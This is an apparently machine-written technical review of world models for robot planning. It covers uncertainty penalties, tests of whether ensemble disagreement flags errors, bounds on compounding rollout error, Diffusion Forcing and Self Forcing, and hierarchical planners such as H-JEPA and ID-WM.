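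Averaging over an ensemble does not by itself keep a planner away from unfamiliar plans. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here r is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u is the estimated error of the model's prediction, and λ sets how much that error counts. Suppose a familiar grasp has a predicted reward of 9 and an estimated error of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 10 and an estimated error of 4. With λ = 1, their penalised rewards are 8.5 and 6, so the agent prefers the familiar grasp.

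Yu and colleagues designed MOPO for *offline* learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't test what it learns in the real environment. They prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, then a policy's expected total reward in the real environment is at least its total penalised reward inside the model. A policy that scores well despite the penalty would therefore also do well in the real environment. In practice nobody has a u with that property, so MOPO uses an estimate based on the variance that its networks predict.

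MOReL, another method from 2020, instead sets a threshold for uncertainty and ends the rollout with a large penalty when the agent crosses it. MOPO's gradual penalty lets an agent pass through an uncertain region if the reward beyond it is large enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots.

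### Do the estimates detect wrong predictions?

All of these methods depend on uncertainty being high where the model is wrong. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this with an ensemble of three DINO-WM predictors on the block-pushing task. To measure errors in physical terms, they trained a separate network to read the block's position from the latent state.

Disagreement was a useful warning for one-step predictions under familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.56. When a prediction from the worst quarter was paired with one from the rest, disagreement was higher for the worse prediction about 80% of the time. But planning requires warnings about whole rollouts, and by the fifteenth step the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

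A more serious problem was that disagreement did not reliably rise with physical error when the environment changed. When the floor became slippery partway through, so that the block kept sliding after a push, the physical error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any physical change did.

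The cause was that all three predictors barely used the block's motion from one frame to the next, which is where friction shows. Replacing the past frames with copies of the current one changed their error by only a few percent. Every training run had used the same friction, so nothing in training required them to detect it. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help unless its members also learned to use the block's motion. They tested only one task, and their predictors had much less training than the published model, though that model also ignored motion.

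Errors can go undetected in another way in Dreamer-style recurrent models. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran 50-step rollouts of four simulated tasks, including a walking and a hopping robot. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, ensemble disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar rollouts, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the truth. The predicted states seem to return towards situations common in training, where the ensemble agrees. The predicted rewards were also too high on average, probably because the agent was doing well in those common situations. A penalty based on disagreement would miss these errors, and a policy trained in such rollouts could learn to rely on them. Khan and Šiljak did not see the same return towards common situations in DINO-WM, where disagreement kept growing along the rollout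 but became worse at identifying bad predictions.

Video generators are usually too large for anyone to train several copies. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), Mei, Yin and colleagues instead train a small added network to estimate the probability that each small part of each frame is accurate to within a chosen tolerance. Its training rewards *calibration*, meaning that about 70% of the parts given a 70% chance of being accurate should turn out to be accurate. An earlier method, from *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025), works on models whose internals are hidden but gives only one score per task.

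On recordings of a real robot arm, the probabilities were well calibrated, and the heatmaps highlighted objects that the model had made up, such as a carrot. The link between confidence and error was still weak, with correlations of −0.373 and −0.172 for two versions of the method, where −1 would be perfect. Probabilities can be well calibrated without showing which predictions are more likely to be wrong. For example, a forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 70% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The heatmaps also responded to unfamiliar objects and lighting in 50 further recordings, but the theoretical guarantee covers only conditions like those in training. Mei and colleagues did not test whether a planner would choose better actions with these estimates.

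A more direct check is to compare each prediction with what then happens. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, the gap between the predicted and observed latent states doubled on the slippery floor, while disagreement fell. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses this gap to adjust a *safety filter*, a component that overrides dangerous actions. The filter considers a range of states around the model's prediction, widens the range when recent predictions have been poor, and acts on the worst case within it. But the robot can measure the gap only after acting, which is too late if the first mistake breaks the mug.

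### The cost of caution

An agent that avoids everything uncertain may never find a better way to act. Yu and colleagues raise this concern, noting that the recordings may contain only mediocre behaviour or come from a different task. A safety filter can also be needlessly cautious, because it has to treat a safe situation and a dangerous one alike if the latent state omits what distinguishes them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure this excess caution.

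*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the objection to penalizing uncertainty with two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and all the recorded data come from it. The ensemble's uncertainty about the other is about ten times higher, so an agent with a large enough penalty always plays the first, even if the second pays out every time. The paper's alternative is to train a policy across the range of models that fit the data and give it a memory of what has happened so far. That policy tries the second machine a few times, then keeps playing whichever is better. If the second machine is worse, the agent loses a little on those tries.

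The same approach works beyond slot machines. Across 33 standard datasets, the method, NEUBAY, performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. In the more realistic tasks, it did best when the recorded behaviour was poor, because there was more to gain by departing from it. NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement, but to stop rollouts that have become unreliable rather than to penalise unfamiliar actions. Experimenting is reasonable when a failed attempt does little harm, so a household robot can try a new grip on a plastic mug but should be more careful with a glass one.

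Replanning often from new observations limits the damage from a bad plan, but it does not prevent the planner from exploiting the model's errors. The gradient search in Liu and colleagues' maze replanned throughout each episode and still failed about a third of the time. If a model wrongly predicts that the gripper can pass through the edge of a cupboard door, a new camera image will show that the gripper has stopped, but the next search can choose the same route again.

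Caselli and colleagues compared replanning with following the original sequence of intermediate targets. Both methods kept the search close to recorded actions. Replanning succeeded more often on goals 75 steps away (32.7% vs. 22.0%), but following the original sequence succeeded more often on goals 50 steps away (64.0% vs. 48.7%). They suggest that constant replanning can disrupt a sequence that was already good.

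New data can correct the model itself. Once the gripper has hit the door, the robot has a recording of the case the model got wrong, and retraining on it can remove the false shortcut. Plan2Explore, a method from 2020, seeks out such cases by rewarding the agent for going where the ensemble disagrees. That reward would not have led the agent to the slippery floor, where disagreement fell. Khan and Šiljak expect that training on floors with different amounts of friction would fix that failure, but training would still not push a model to learn about anything else that stayed constant in its data.

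## Why do predictions drift over long rollouts, and what limits the drift?

A model carries its earlier mistakes forward through a rollout and adds new ones at every step. How fast the total error grows depends on whether the environment preserves, shrinks or amplifies small errors. Suppose a model places a mug one centimetre from its true position. While the mug stands on the counter, the error stays the same. If the mug slides to the bottom of a round sink, the error shrinks, because the mug ends up in the same place from either starting point. If the mug is teetering on the edge of the counter, the error can grow to a metre, because the mug falls from one position and not from the other.

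### How fast errors grow

Let e be the largest error that the model adds in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step of its dynamics can stretch the gap between two states. If the gap between rollout and reality is now E, the next step can stretch it to L × E and add another e:

next gap ≤ L × E + e.

Starting from a correct state, the gap is at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. After H steps, the sum comes to

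gap ≤ e(Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1),

or simply eH when L is 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this bound and extend it to random environments. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern for latent world models, with all distances measured between latent states.

A small difference in L changes the bound greatly over a long rollout. With e = 0.01 and a rollout of 100 steps, the bound is about 26 when L is 1.05 and 1 when L is 1. When L is 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout. L also determines how much a more accurate model helps. If L is 1, cutting e to a tenth lets the model predict ten times as far before the bound reaches a given size. If L is 1.05, the bound stays below 1 for 36 steps, and cutting e to a tenth extends this to only 80 steps.

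This bound assumes the worst case, in which every step adds the largest possible error in the direction that the dynamics stretch most. If L is 1 and the errors are independent, with a typical size of 0.01 and random directions, the typical gap after 100 steps is 0.1, compared with a bound of 1. But some systems, including simple linear ones, reach the bound.

The L in the formula can be the model's or the environment's, whichever is smaller. Developers can therefore limit drift by restricting how sharply a network's output responds to its input, and Asadi and colleagues found that this helped in their experiments. But restricting it too much increases the one-step error. For example, a model that predicts the same state for every input has an L of zero but a huge one-step error.

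In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather or a pendulum hung from another pendulum, nearby states keep moving apart. Even a perfect model's predictions therefore drift from reality, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. If the error grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, a starting error of 0.01 becomes 1.3 after 100 steps.

Contact can cause as much error in a single step. If a gripper closes one millimetre too far to the left, it may miss a mug's handle and leave the mug ten centimetres from where the model predicted. The error has then grown a hundredfold, so L is at least 100 for that step. If the outcome switches abruptly at an exact position, no finite L exists and the bound guarantees nothing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists such sudden jumps, hidden state and branching futures among the reasons long open-loop rollouts are brittle in scenes with a lot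 of contact. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) objects that the phrase "compounding error" does not specify which errors grow. It argues from driving and trajectory-prediction benchmarks that rollouts keep plausible positions and speeds but lose the effects of mass, friction and contact.

### What drift does to predicted reward

Planners and policies care about total reward, so they need to know how one-step errors affect it. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

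value error ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Here ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step, and half of ε_T is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. With a discount of γ, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The second term squares that number because the model can go wrong at any of those steps, and each mistake can distort every later reward prediction.

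Suppose a model predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. When γ is 0.9, the lemma allows a value error of up to 0.9 out of a possible 10. When γ is 0.99, it allows an error of up to 99 out of a possible 100, so the bound is almost uninformative.

Lobel and Parr show that the lemma overstates the worst-case error over long horizons. Its standard proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and real distributions still overlap, which is at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps. This gives an exact worst-case error of 0.83 out of 10 for the shorter horizon and about 50 out of 100 for the longer one. That error occurs in a very simple environment where the agent stays forever in a state that gives one point per step, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of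 falling into a state that gives nothing.

The limit on drift is looser if a policy chooses actions inside the rollout, because errors in the predicted state can change its actions slightly. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that the stretching factor can rise from L to L(1 + L_π), where L_π measures how sharply the policy's action changes with the state. With L = 0.95 and L_π = 0.1, the factor is 1.045, so errors that would have shrunk can grow. This too is a worst case, since a policy that keeps steering back to a fixed path will shrink the gap between the predicted and real states.

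### Training on real frames, running on predicted ones

The bound assumes that e and L hold wherever the rollout goes, but training usually covers only recorded data. In *teacher forcing*, the standard method, the model receives real past frames and learns to predict the next one. At run time, only the first few frames are real. After that, the model continues from its own generated frames, which may have slightly wrong colours or a smudged door edge. It did not train on such frames, so it may make larger errors on them, which lead to stranger frames and still larger errors. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*. In generated video, it often makes colours grow steadily more saturated.

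Researchers can measure drift by running the same model from true past states and from its own predictions. *SkyJEPA* (2026) makes this comparison for four-rotor drones and finds a much smaller gap between the two runs for a model that predicts latent states than for its baseline.

One remedy is to train on longer predictions, so that errors several steps ahead count in the loss. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models*, tested this in simulation, where they could compare each predicted frame with what really happened. Their numbers are squared errors, so lower is better:

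| Model | 10 frames ahead | 30 frames | 50 frames | 60 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 frames | 2.76 | 25.38 | 55.57 | 62.32 |
| Trained on 30 frames | not reported | 25.81 | 37.55 | 44.59 |
| Trained on 10 frames, with energy structure | 2.56 | 23.82 | 51.18 | 53.03 |
| Trained on 30 frames, with energy structure | not reported | 24.38 | 33.65 | 38.93 |

Training on 30 frames cut the squared error at 60 frames by 28% but raised the average absolute error from 95 to 103. Squared error gives more weight to large mistakes, so training on longer predictions probably replaced some large mistakes with many small ones. It also uses more memory and computation, because each update has to process more frames.

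The rows with energy structure show a different remedy, borrowed from physics. The model splits its latent state into positions and momenta, and a learned energy function determines how they change, with a separate term for friction. This stops the rollout from gaining or losing energy without a physical cause. Robots' success rate on a set of simulated household tasks rose only slightly, from 66.7% to 68.5%. The researchers caution that friction, outside forces and contact, which are common in household tasks, weaken the guarantee.

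Another remedy is to add noise to the past frames, so that the model learns not to rely on every detail. Huang and colleagues object that this makes video less consistent from frame to frame and slows generation. They add that it does not remove the mismatch, because random noise does not look like a model's own mistakes.

### Diffusion Forcing

Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Forcing*, developed the idea of noisy history into a general training method. A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It learns to do this from real images with known amounts of added noise. Ordinary video diffusion adds the same amount to every frame of a clip, whereas Diffusion Forcing chooses a separate amount for each:

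1. Take a recorded sequence of frames.
2. For each frame, draw a noise level at random, anywhere from none to pure noise, and add that much noise.
3. Go through the frames in order. At each one, give the network the noisy frame, its noise level and a running summary of the earlier noisy frames. The network predicts the noise in the current frame, and the summary is updated.
4. Add up the squared errors of these predictions over all the frames, adjust the network to reduce them, and start again with another sequence.

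The network therefore learns to predict from past frames of any quality. At run time, it generates a clean frame but then updates its summary as if that frame were slightly noisy, so a small flaw in the frame has less influence on the next one. In videos of Minecraft and of a 3D maze game, rollouts stayed stable for 1,000 frames, far beyond the length of the training clips. The same network trained with teacher forcing or ordinary video diffusion soon diverged.

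Noise levels can also mark unreliable camera images so that the network relies on them less. In a task where a robot arm had to swap two pieces of fruit, a Diffusion Forcing policy succeeded 80% of the time. When the researchers added visual distractions or covered the camera, and marked those images as noisy, it still succeeded 76% of the time. A next-frame diffusion model, which had to treat the bad images as accurate, succeeded 48% of the time.

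### Self Forcing

Huang and colleagues train on the model's actual mistakes instead of artificial noise. They start from a pretrained video generator, adapted to remove noise in four steps instead of the usual fifty or so. Training then works like this:

1. Choose at random how many of the four denoising steps to run for this video. Over many videos, every step gets some training.
2. Generate the first frame from noise and store the network's internal representation of it.
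3. Generate each later frame from noise in the same way, using the stored representations of the model's own earlier frames. No recorded frames come in.
4. Score the finished video as a whole by how far the model's videos differ, as a population, from realistic ones. In the main version, a larger pretrained video model supplies the standard of realism.
5. Adjust the network to reduce that difference. To save memory, trace the effect of each change only through the last denoising step of each frame.

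The researchers compared training methods on VBench, which scores generated video for visual quality and how well it matches a text prompt. Each model generated either three compressed frames at a time or one. Generating one at a time takes more steps, so errors have more chances to build up.

| Training method | Three frames at a time | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 83.58 | 80.34 |
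| Diffusion Forcing | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| Teacher forcing, four steps and whole-video loss | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Diffusion Forcing, four steps and whole-video loss | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| Self Forcing | 84.31 | 84.26 |

Only Self Forcing kept its score when generating one frame at a time. The fairest comparison is with the two rows above it, which share its loss and number of denoising steps. The extra training took only about an hour and a half on 64 graphics cards, not counting the training of the original generator.

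The original generator makes five-second clips, and quality still declines in videos much longer than those in training. For long videos, the model keeps only its most recent frames, so it loses any record of places that went out of view earlier. The memory-saving shortcut in step 5 may also make long-range connections harder to learn. The mismatch doesn't account for all drift, since *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) describes colour shifts and blur in models trained on their own rollouts.

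### Stable video and accurate prediction

A video can look stable for a long time without predicting what would really have happened. The 1,000-frame Diffusion Forcing rollouts still showed a consistent 3D world when checked by eye. Self Forcing's loss rewards realistic videos, so a video in which the mug lands upright can score as well as one in which it tips over, even if the real mug would tip. Neither the visual check nor the loss measures how long a prediction stays correct. Chen, Zhan and colleagues' simulation did compare predictions with real outcomes, and the error at 60 frames was 23 times the error at 10.

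*LeHami* (2026) shows that a predicted motion can look right to a viewer even when the object's position is wrong. Thirty steps into a rollout of a pendulum that loses no energy, LeWorldModel's predicted pendulum still swung about as widely as the real one. But 98% of its error came from lost correlation, which means the predicted pendulum was in the wrong place at any given moment. A robot that used this prediction to time a grab would miss.

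With a weight on a spring, models without built-in physical structure failed in the opposite way. They predicted the timing of the weight's movement well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 between predicted and real positions, but underestimated how far it moved. This underestimate accounted for 79% and 83% of their position error, compared with 5% for LeHami, which builds the structure of mechanics into its latent dynamics.

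Slow error growth is not always a good sign either. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on simple simulated tasks. MoSim was fairly accurate at first, but its error grew exponentially. The other three drifted less, perhaps because they gradually lost information about the particular scene and predicted what usually happens instead. On a task with a spinning object, error went down over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

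### Drift and real randomness

Some of the gap between a rollout and reality comes from chance, as with the sticky latch that opens on 70% of pulls. If a model has to give one prediction and training penalises squared error, its best answer is a door that is 70% open. The next step of the rollout then starts from a state that never occurs. In video, averaging possible futures this way produces blur.

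In a better model, the door opens in 70% of rollouts and stays shut in the other 30%, so the planner can see that it may need a second plan. It can't see this from an average prediction, yet the average scores better on the usual measure, mean squared error. If an open door counts as 1 and a shut one as 0, predicting 0.7 every time gives an error of 0.21, while sampling with the correct probabilities gives 0.42.

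Chance also makes single rollouts a poor test of a model. With five such latches in a row, a rollout from a perfect model matches reality on all five only about 7% of the time. A fair test compares many rollouts with many real outcomes. The version of Asadi and colleagues' bound for random outcomes likewise compares distributions, using the average distance that probability would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one.

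How well a model can represent chance depends on its design. A network that predicts a bell-shaped distribution can handle a mug that slides a little more or less than expected, but for the latch, its single peak would fall on a half-open door. Diffusion models can generate either outcome. Diffusion Forcing can also keep distant frames noisier than near ones while it plans, since a small uncertainty now becomes a large one later. Its planner averages the predicted reward over several sampled futures, rather than averaging the futures themselves. It earned more reward than every method it was compared with in six maze environments.

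### Shorter rollouts and fresh observations

The simplest way to limit drift is to stop the rollout early. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, do this in *model-based policy optimization*, or MBPO. Many earlier methods trained a policy on long rollouts that began where the task begins. MBPO uses a large number of short ones that branch off from real experience:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and save every state it visits.
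2. Train an ensemble of models on the saved data.
3. Pick saved states at random and roll the model forward k steps from each, with the current policy choosing the actions.
4. Update the policy on these short rollouts, 20 to 40 times for every real step, and repeat.

Because the rollouts start at points throughout the task, short rollouts can cover a task of 1,000 steps. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO learned as much from 300,000 real steps as SAC, a leading method without a world model, did from 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best results came from raising the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training, although keeping it at 1 retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn well.

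In Janner and colleagues' first bound for branched rollouts, the penalty for model error grows in proportion to the rollout length, k, and the best guarantee comes from k = 0, which means not using the model. The bound favoured longer rollouts only after they measured the model's error under new policies and found it was smaller than the worst case.

Very short rollouts can also make a policy short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, in the extreme case, the policy maximizes only immediate reward. MBPO avoids this by learning a separate estimate of the reward that follows each action. That estimate can also be wrong, so shortening the rollout shifts part of the prediction problem to another network.

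Ni and colleagues use long rollouts instead, and keep them stable with two changes. They train 100 networks, where MBPO-style methods often use about five, and they normalise the signals inside each network. Normalising limits how far each predicted step can move the state, so drift can grow linearly with the rollout's length but not exponentially. This prevents absurd predictions, but a state can stay within a sensible range and still be wrong.

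A model can also skip the intermediate steps. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes a model that takes the current state and a sequence of actions, and predicts the final state directly. It never uses its own output as input, so errors cannot compound. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With four actions to choose from at each step, there are about a million ten-step sequences. The recordings will contain few of them, so the model has to generalise from much sparser data.

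Fresh observations remove most of the drift that has built up. With e = 0.01 and L = 1.05, a robot that observes the scene every ten steps relies only on predictions with an error bound below 0.13, whereas the bound reaches 26 after 100 steps without an observation. However, frequent observations don't help the robot choose its first move toward a distant goal. If the goal is 100 steps away, the planner has to predict the whole route to choose that move, unless it can plan in larger jumps.

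## Can planning at several timescales reach distant goals?

A robot fetching a mug can first plan in rough stages: go to the cupboard, open the door, grip the mug. It then needs detailed motor commands only for the first stage. In *hierarchical planning*, a high-level model predicts over long time steps, and its predictions serve as *subgoals*, or intermediate states to aim for. A low-level model predicts over short time steps, and a planner uses it to search for actions that reach the next subgoal.

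Researchers have tried planning at several timescales in many forms. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh described *options*, small policies such as "open the door" that an agent can choose as if each were a single action. Director, a 2022 agent, learned from images to set subgoals for a lower-level policy, but it needed rewards for a particular task. The newer systems in this section learn from recordings without rewards, and a person can give them a new goal as a picture or a target state.

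Suppose a planner has three levels, each taking steps twice as long as the level below, and the goal is 64 bottom-level steps away. One top-level step covers four bottom-level steps, so the top level plans 16 steps to the goal. The middle level plans two steps to reach the first top-level subgoal, and the bottom level plans two steps to reach the first middle-level subgoal. With one candidate plan per level, the planner predicts 20 steps instead of 64, and its longest rollout is 16 steps.

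Planning takes fewer steps because the later stages are left rough; planning the whole route at every level would take 16 + 32 + 64 = 112 steps. The top level also has to simplify its choices. With four possible actions per step, there are 256 four-step sequences. If the top level treated each sequence as a separate choice, it would have 256¹⁶ possible plans, as many as the 4⁶⁴ plans of a single-level planner. Hierarchical models therefore compress each stretch of actions into a short list of numbers called a *macro-action*.

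*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents a two-level system called HWM and measures both effects. In randomly generated mazes, HWM solved 83% of the longest routes with compressed macro-actions, and 37% when the researchers joined the actions end to end instead. On robot video, the low-level model needed up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead, while the high-level model needed one. The low-level model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the high-level model beyond about 1.5 seconds.

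### How H-JEPA works

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks up to four JEPAs, with LeWorldModel at the bottom. Each level has its own latent space, state encoder, action encoder and predictor. The state encoder takes a camera image at level 1 and, at higher levels, every second latent state from the level below. The action encoder summarises the actions between two consecutive latent states.

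In the maze task, a simulated four-legged robot receives eight motor commands per simulator step. One step at level 1 covers five simulator steps, and one step at level 3 covers 20. A level-3 step therefore spans 160 motor commands, which the action encoders turn into a macro-action of four numbers.

The training loss at each level is

loss = average of ‖predicted latent state − actual latent state‖² + λ × SIGReg,

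where λ sets the weight of SIGReg, the term that keeps the latent states spread out, as in LeWorldModel. It projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve. All levels train together, so prediction errors at the higher levels also change the encoders below them.

Planning runs from the top down:

1. The encoders turn the current image and the goal picture into latent states at every level.
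2. Gradient search at the top level finds macro-actions whose predicted end state is close to the goal. It stays within the range of macro-actions common in training, which limits model exploitation.
3. The first state in that plan becomes the subgoal for the level below. The lower level searches for actions that reach it, and compares its own prediction with the subgoal in the upper level's latent space. Details that the upper level has dropped therefore don't have to match.
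4. The process repeats down to level 1, which produces motor commands. The robot carries out ten simulator steps, takes a new image and replans at every level.

### Success with two, three and four levels

Zhang and colleagues compared H-JEPA with LeWorldModel alone on 50 simulated tasks of each kind, using three training runs. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
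|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Moving between four rooms | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Picking up and placing a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

Three levels worked best in the first three tasks, and in the maze they also used less computation than one level. On Push-T, success fell sharply with more than two levels. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is a lack of training data. Each training clip must fit within one recorded episode, and models with more levels need longer clips, at least 61 simulator steps for three levels and 121 for four. Push-T episodes average only 125 steps, so in each pass through the data the three-level model got 58% as many training transitions as the one-level model, and the four-level model got 14%.

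Another result fits this explanation for the four-level model. Planning with its bottom level alone solved only 1% of the Push-T tasks, so the long jumps at the top were not the only problem. The three-level model solved 31% with its bottom level alone but only 17% with all three levels, so its upper levels made planning worse. The researchers did not test whether longer episodes or more training would fix either model.

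The kind of data used to train each level also matters. In a separate maze experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the two levels of a model one after the other. The model succeeded 67% of the time when the lower level learned from random exploration and the upper level from purposeful routes, but only 2% of the time when the data was swapped. When both levels learned from a mixture, success was 40% if they were trained one after the other and 54% if they were trained together. Random exploration gives the lower level many different movements to learn from, but it rarely gives the upper level examples of an agent reaching a destination.

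### Why distance to the goal can mislead

These planners judge a plan by the distance between two latent states, which may be a poor measure of the length of the remaining route. Suppose a robot is one metre from its goal, but a wall separates them and the only door is four metres to the left. The route is about eight metres long, and its first half takes the robot farther from the goal. A planner that looks two metres ahead and minimises straight-line distance will stay by the wall, even if its world model is perfect.

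Bai (2026) ran into a similar problem in *LeMario* after training a version of LeWorldModel on Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, and planning with it brought Mario within two and five pixels of nearby goals. But Mario could not reliably jump the first major obstacle or reach a single distant goal.

Latent distance sometimes gives a planner almost no guidance. Zhang and colleagues mapped the latent distance from every point in the maze to a fixed target in one three-level H-JEPA. At level 1, the distance was nearly the same everywhere except close to the target, so gradient search had no clear direction to follow. At higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors.

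Subgoals help because the planner only has to measure distance to somewhere nearby. On a good route, distance to the target should fall the whole way. Along expert routes in the maze, the rank correlation between elapsed time and the fall in distance was 0.48 for the final goal and 0.94 for the next subgoal. This comparison is biased towards subgoals because they came from the expert's own route, whereas a planner first has to find subgoals that good.

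Another approach is to change what the latent space represents. RC-aux (*RC aux Webpage*) trains the latent space to separate states the agent can reach within the planning horizon from states it can reach only later. The planner can then favour routes that are feasible in the time available.

### Longer strides or more abstract states

Unlike a one-level model, H-JEPA predicts over several timescales and has a separate latent space for each level. HWM also predicts over several timescales, but its levels share one latent space. Zhang and colleagues therefore built versions of HWM with the same code, data and training settings as H-JEPA, but without the encoders above level 1.

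These versions also beat the one-level model in all four tasks, so longer strides help even without separate latent spaces. Separate latent spaces helped most in the maze, where three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM. They helped less on the cube task and made little difference in the four rooms or on Push-T.

The researchers also tested abstract states without longer strides. They planned with only the bottom level of each H-JEPA but measured distance to the goal in a higher level's latent space. With the three-level maze model, this solved at most 22% of tasks, compared with 18% for the separately trained one-level model. Longer strides alone solved roughly 40%, and the full system solved 73%. Combining the two changes therefore improved the success rate by about twice the sum of their separate gains. This is probably because subgoals help only if the top-level plan is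 good, and the top-level search needs a distance measure that leads it around walls.

### What the higher levels leave out

Zhang and colleagues tested what each level represents by training small networks to read facts from its latent states. In the maze, the robot's position was easy to read at every level, but its leg pose was harder to read at higher levels. The legs swing back and forth many times while the robot crosses the maze, so their exact pose is hard to predict far ahead. The loss penalises prediction errors, which encourages the upper encoders to drop such details.

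This happened only where fast and slow changes were well separated. For each environment, the researchers calculated the ratio between the typical rates of change of its fastest- and slowest-changing parts. The higher level lost fast-changing detail in the maze, the four rooms and a humanoid task, where the ratio was between 3.1 and 12.7. It kept almost everything on Push-T, the cube task and real robot video, where the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6. Six environments are too few to establish a rule, and some fast motion, such as a steady swing, is easy to predict. But the small ratios all came from manipulation, where a gripper and the object it moves change position at similar speeds, so a household robot may benefit less from abstract states than the maze robot did.

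The same pressure can also make the encoder discard information that planning needs. In DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, the background differs between episodes but stays the same within each one. This made the background the easiest thing to predict, so the encoder kept it and dropped the arm, and planning failed completely. Zhang and colleagues fixed this with an *inverse-dynamics loss*, which trains the model to work out the action from two consecutive latent states. The model can do this only if those states include the arm.

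### ID-WM's reachable subgoals

Subgoals also have to be reachable. A high-level planner can exploit errors in its model and choose a jump that the agent cannot make, such as one straight through a wall. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls these false shortcuts "wormholes". The paper's system, ID-WM, tries to avoid them by having its upper level propose only states that the agent could reach soon.

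The upper level is a diffusion model trained on pairs of states recorded a short time apart. It takes the current state and a list of random numbers and generates a state that the agent could plausibly reach within 25 simulator steps. The same random numbers always give the same result, so a planner can search over them as if they were macro-actions. ID-WM uses the cross-entropy method to find a chain of five such jumps that ends near the goal. A separate low-level model then finds the actions for each jump, and the system replans after the fifth. Unusually large random numbers can produce impossible states, so the planner penalises them.

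Across six simulated tasks, ID-WM raised average success from 41% with a single-level world model to 96%, a relative gain that Zhou and colleagues report as 135%. The models in these tests received exact positions instead of images. On Push-T with random goals, success rose from 21% to 77%. Longer jumps worked better in a version of that task with more varied training data, where 25 short jumps succeeded 6% of the time and five jumps, each five times as long, succeeded 96% of the time.

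ID-WM took 53 seconds to reach a goal, compared with 17 for the single-level planner. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues let the single-level planner replan three times as often, which raised its success on random Push-T goals only from 21% to 28%. They conclude that prediction errors limit its success, rather than too little search. But each search still used the same number of samples, so a larger search might have done better.

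With images, ID-WM's advantage is less clear. Its paper and HWM's both report success on Push-T with goals a known number of steps away:

| Steps to goal | Single-level, HWM paper | HWM, HWM paper | Single-level, ID-WM paper | HWM, ID-WM paper | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% | 0% | 14% | 50% |

Zhou and colleagues wrote their own version of HWM because the code for this variant was not public. ID-WM beat that version at 50 and 75 steps, but the original HWM results are higher than ID-WM's at both distances. The single-level results also differ greatly between the papers, perhaps because the HWM researchers tuned their planners for each distance. Both papers show a large gain from hierarchy, but their results don't show which system is better. When Zhou and colleagues chose the start and goal at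 random, ID-WM succeeded in only 26% of image-based tasks.

### Tests on real robots

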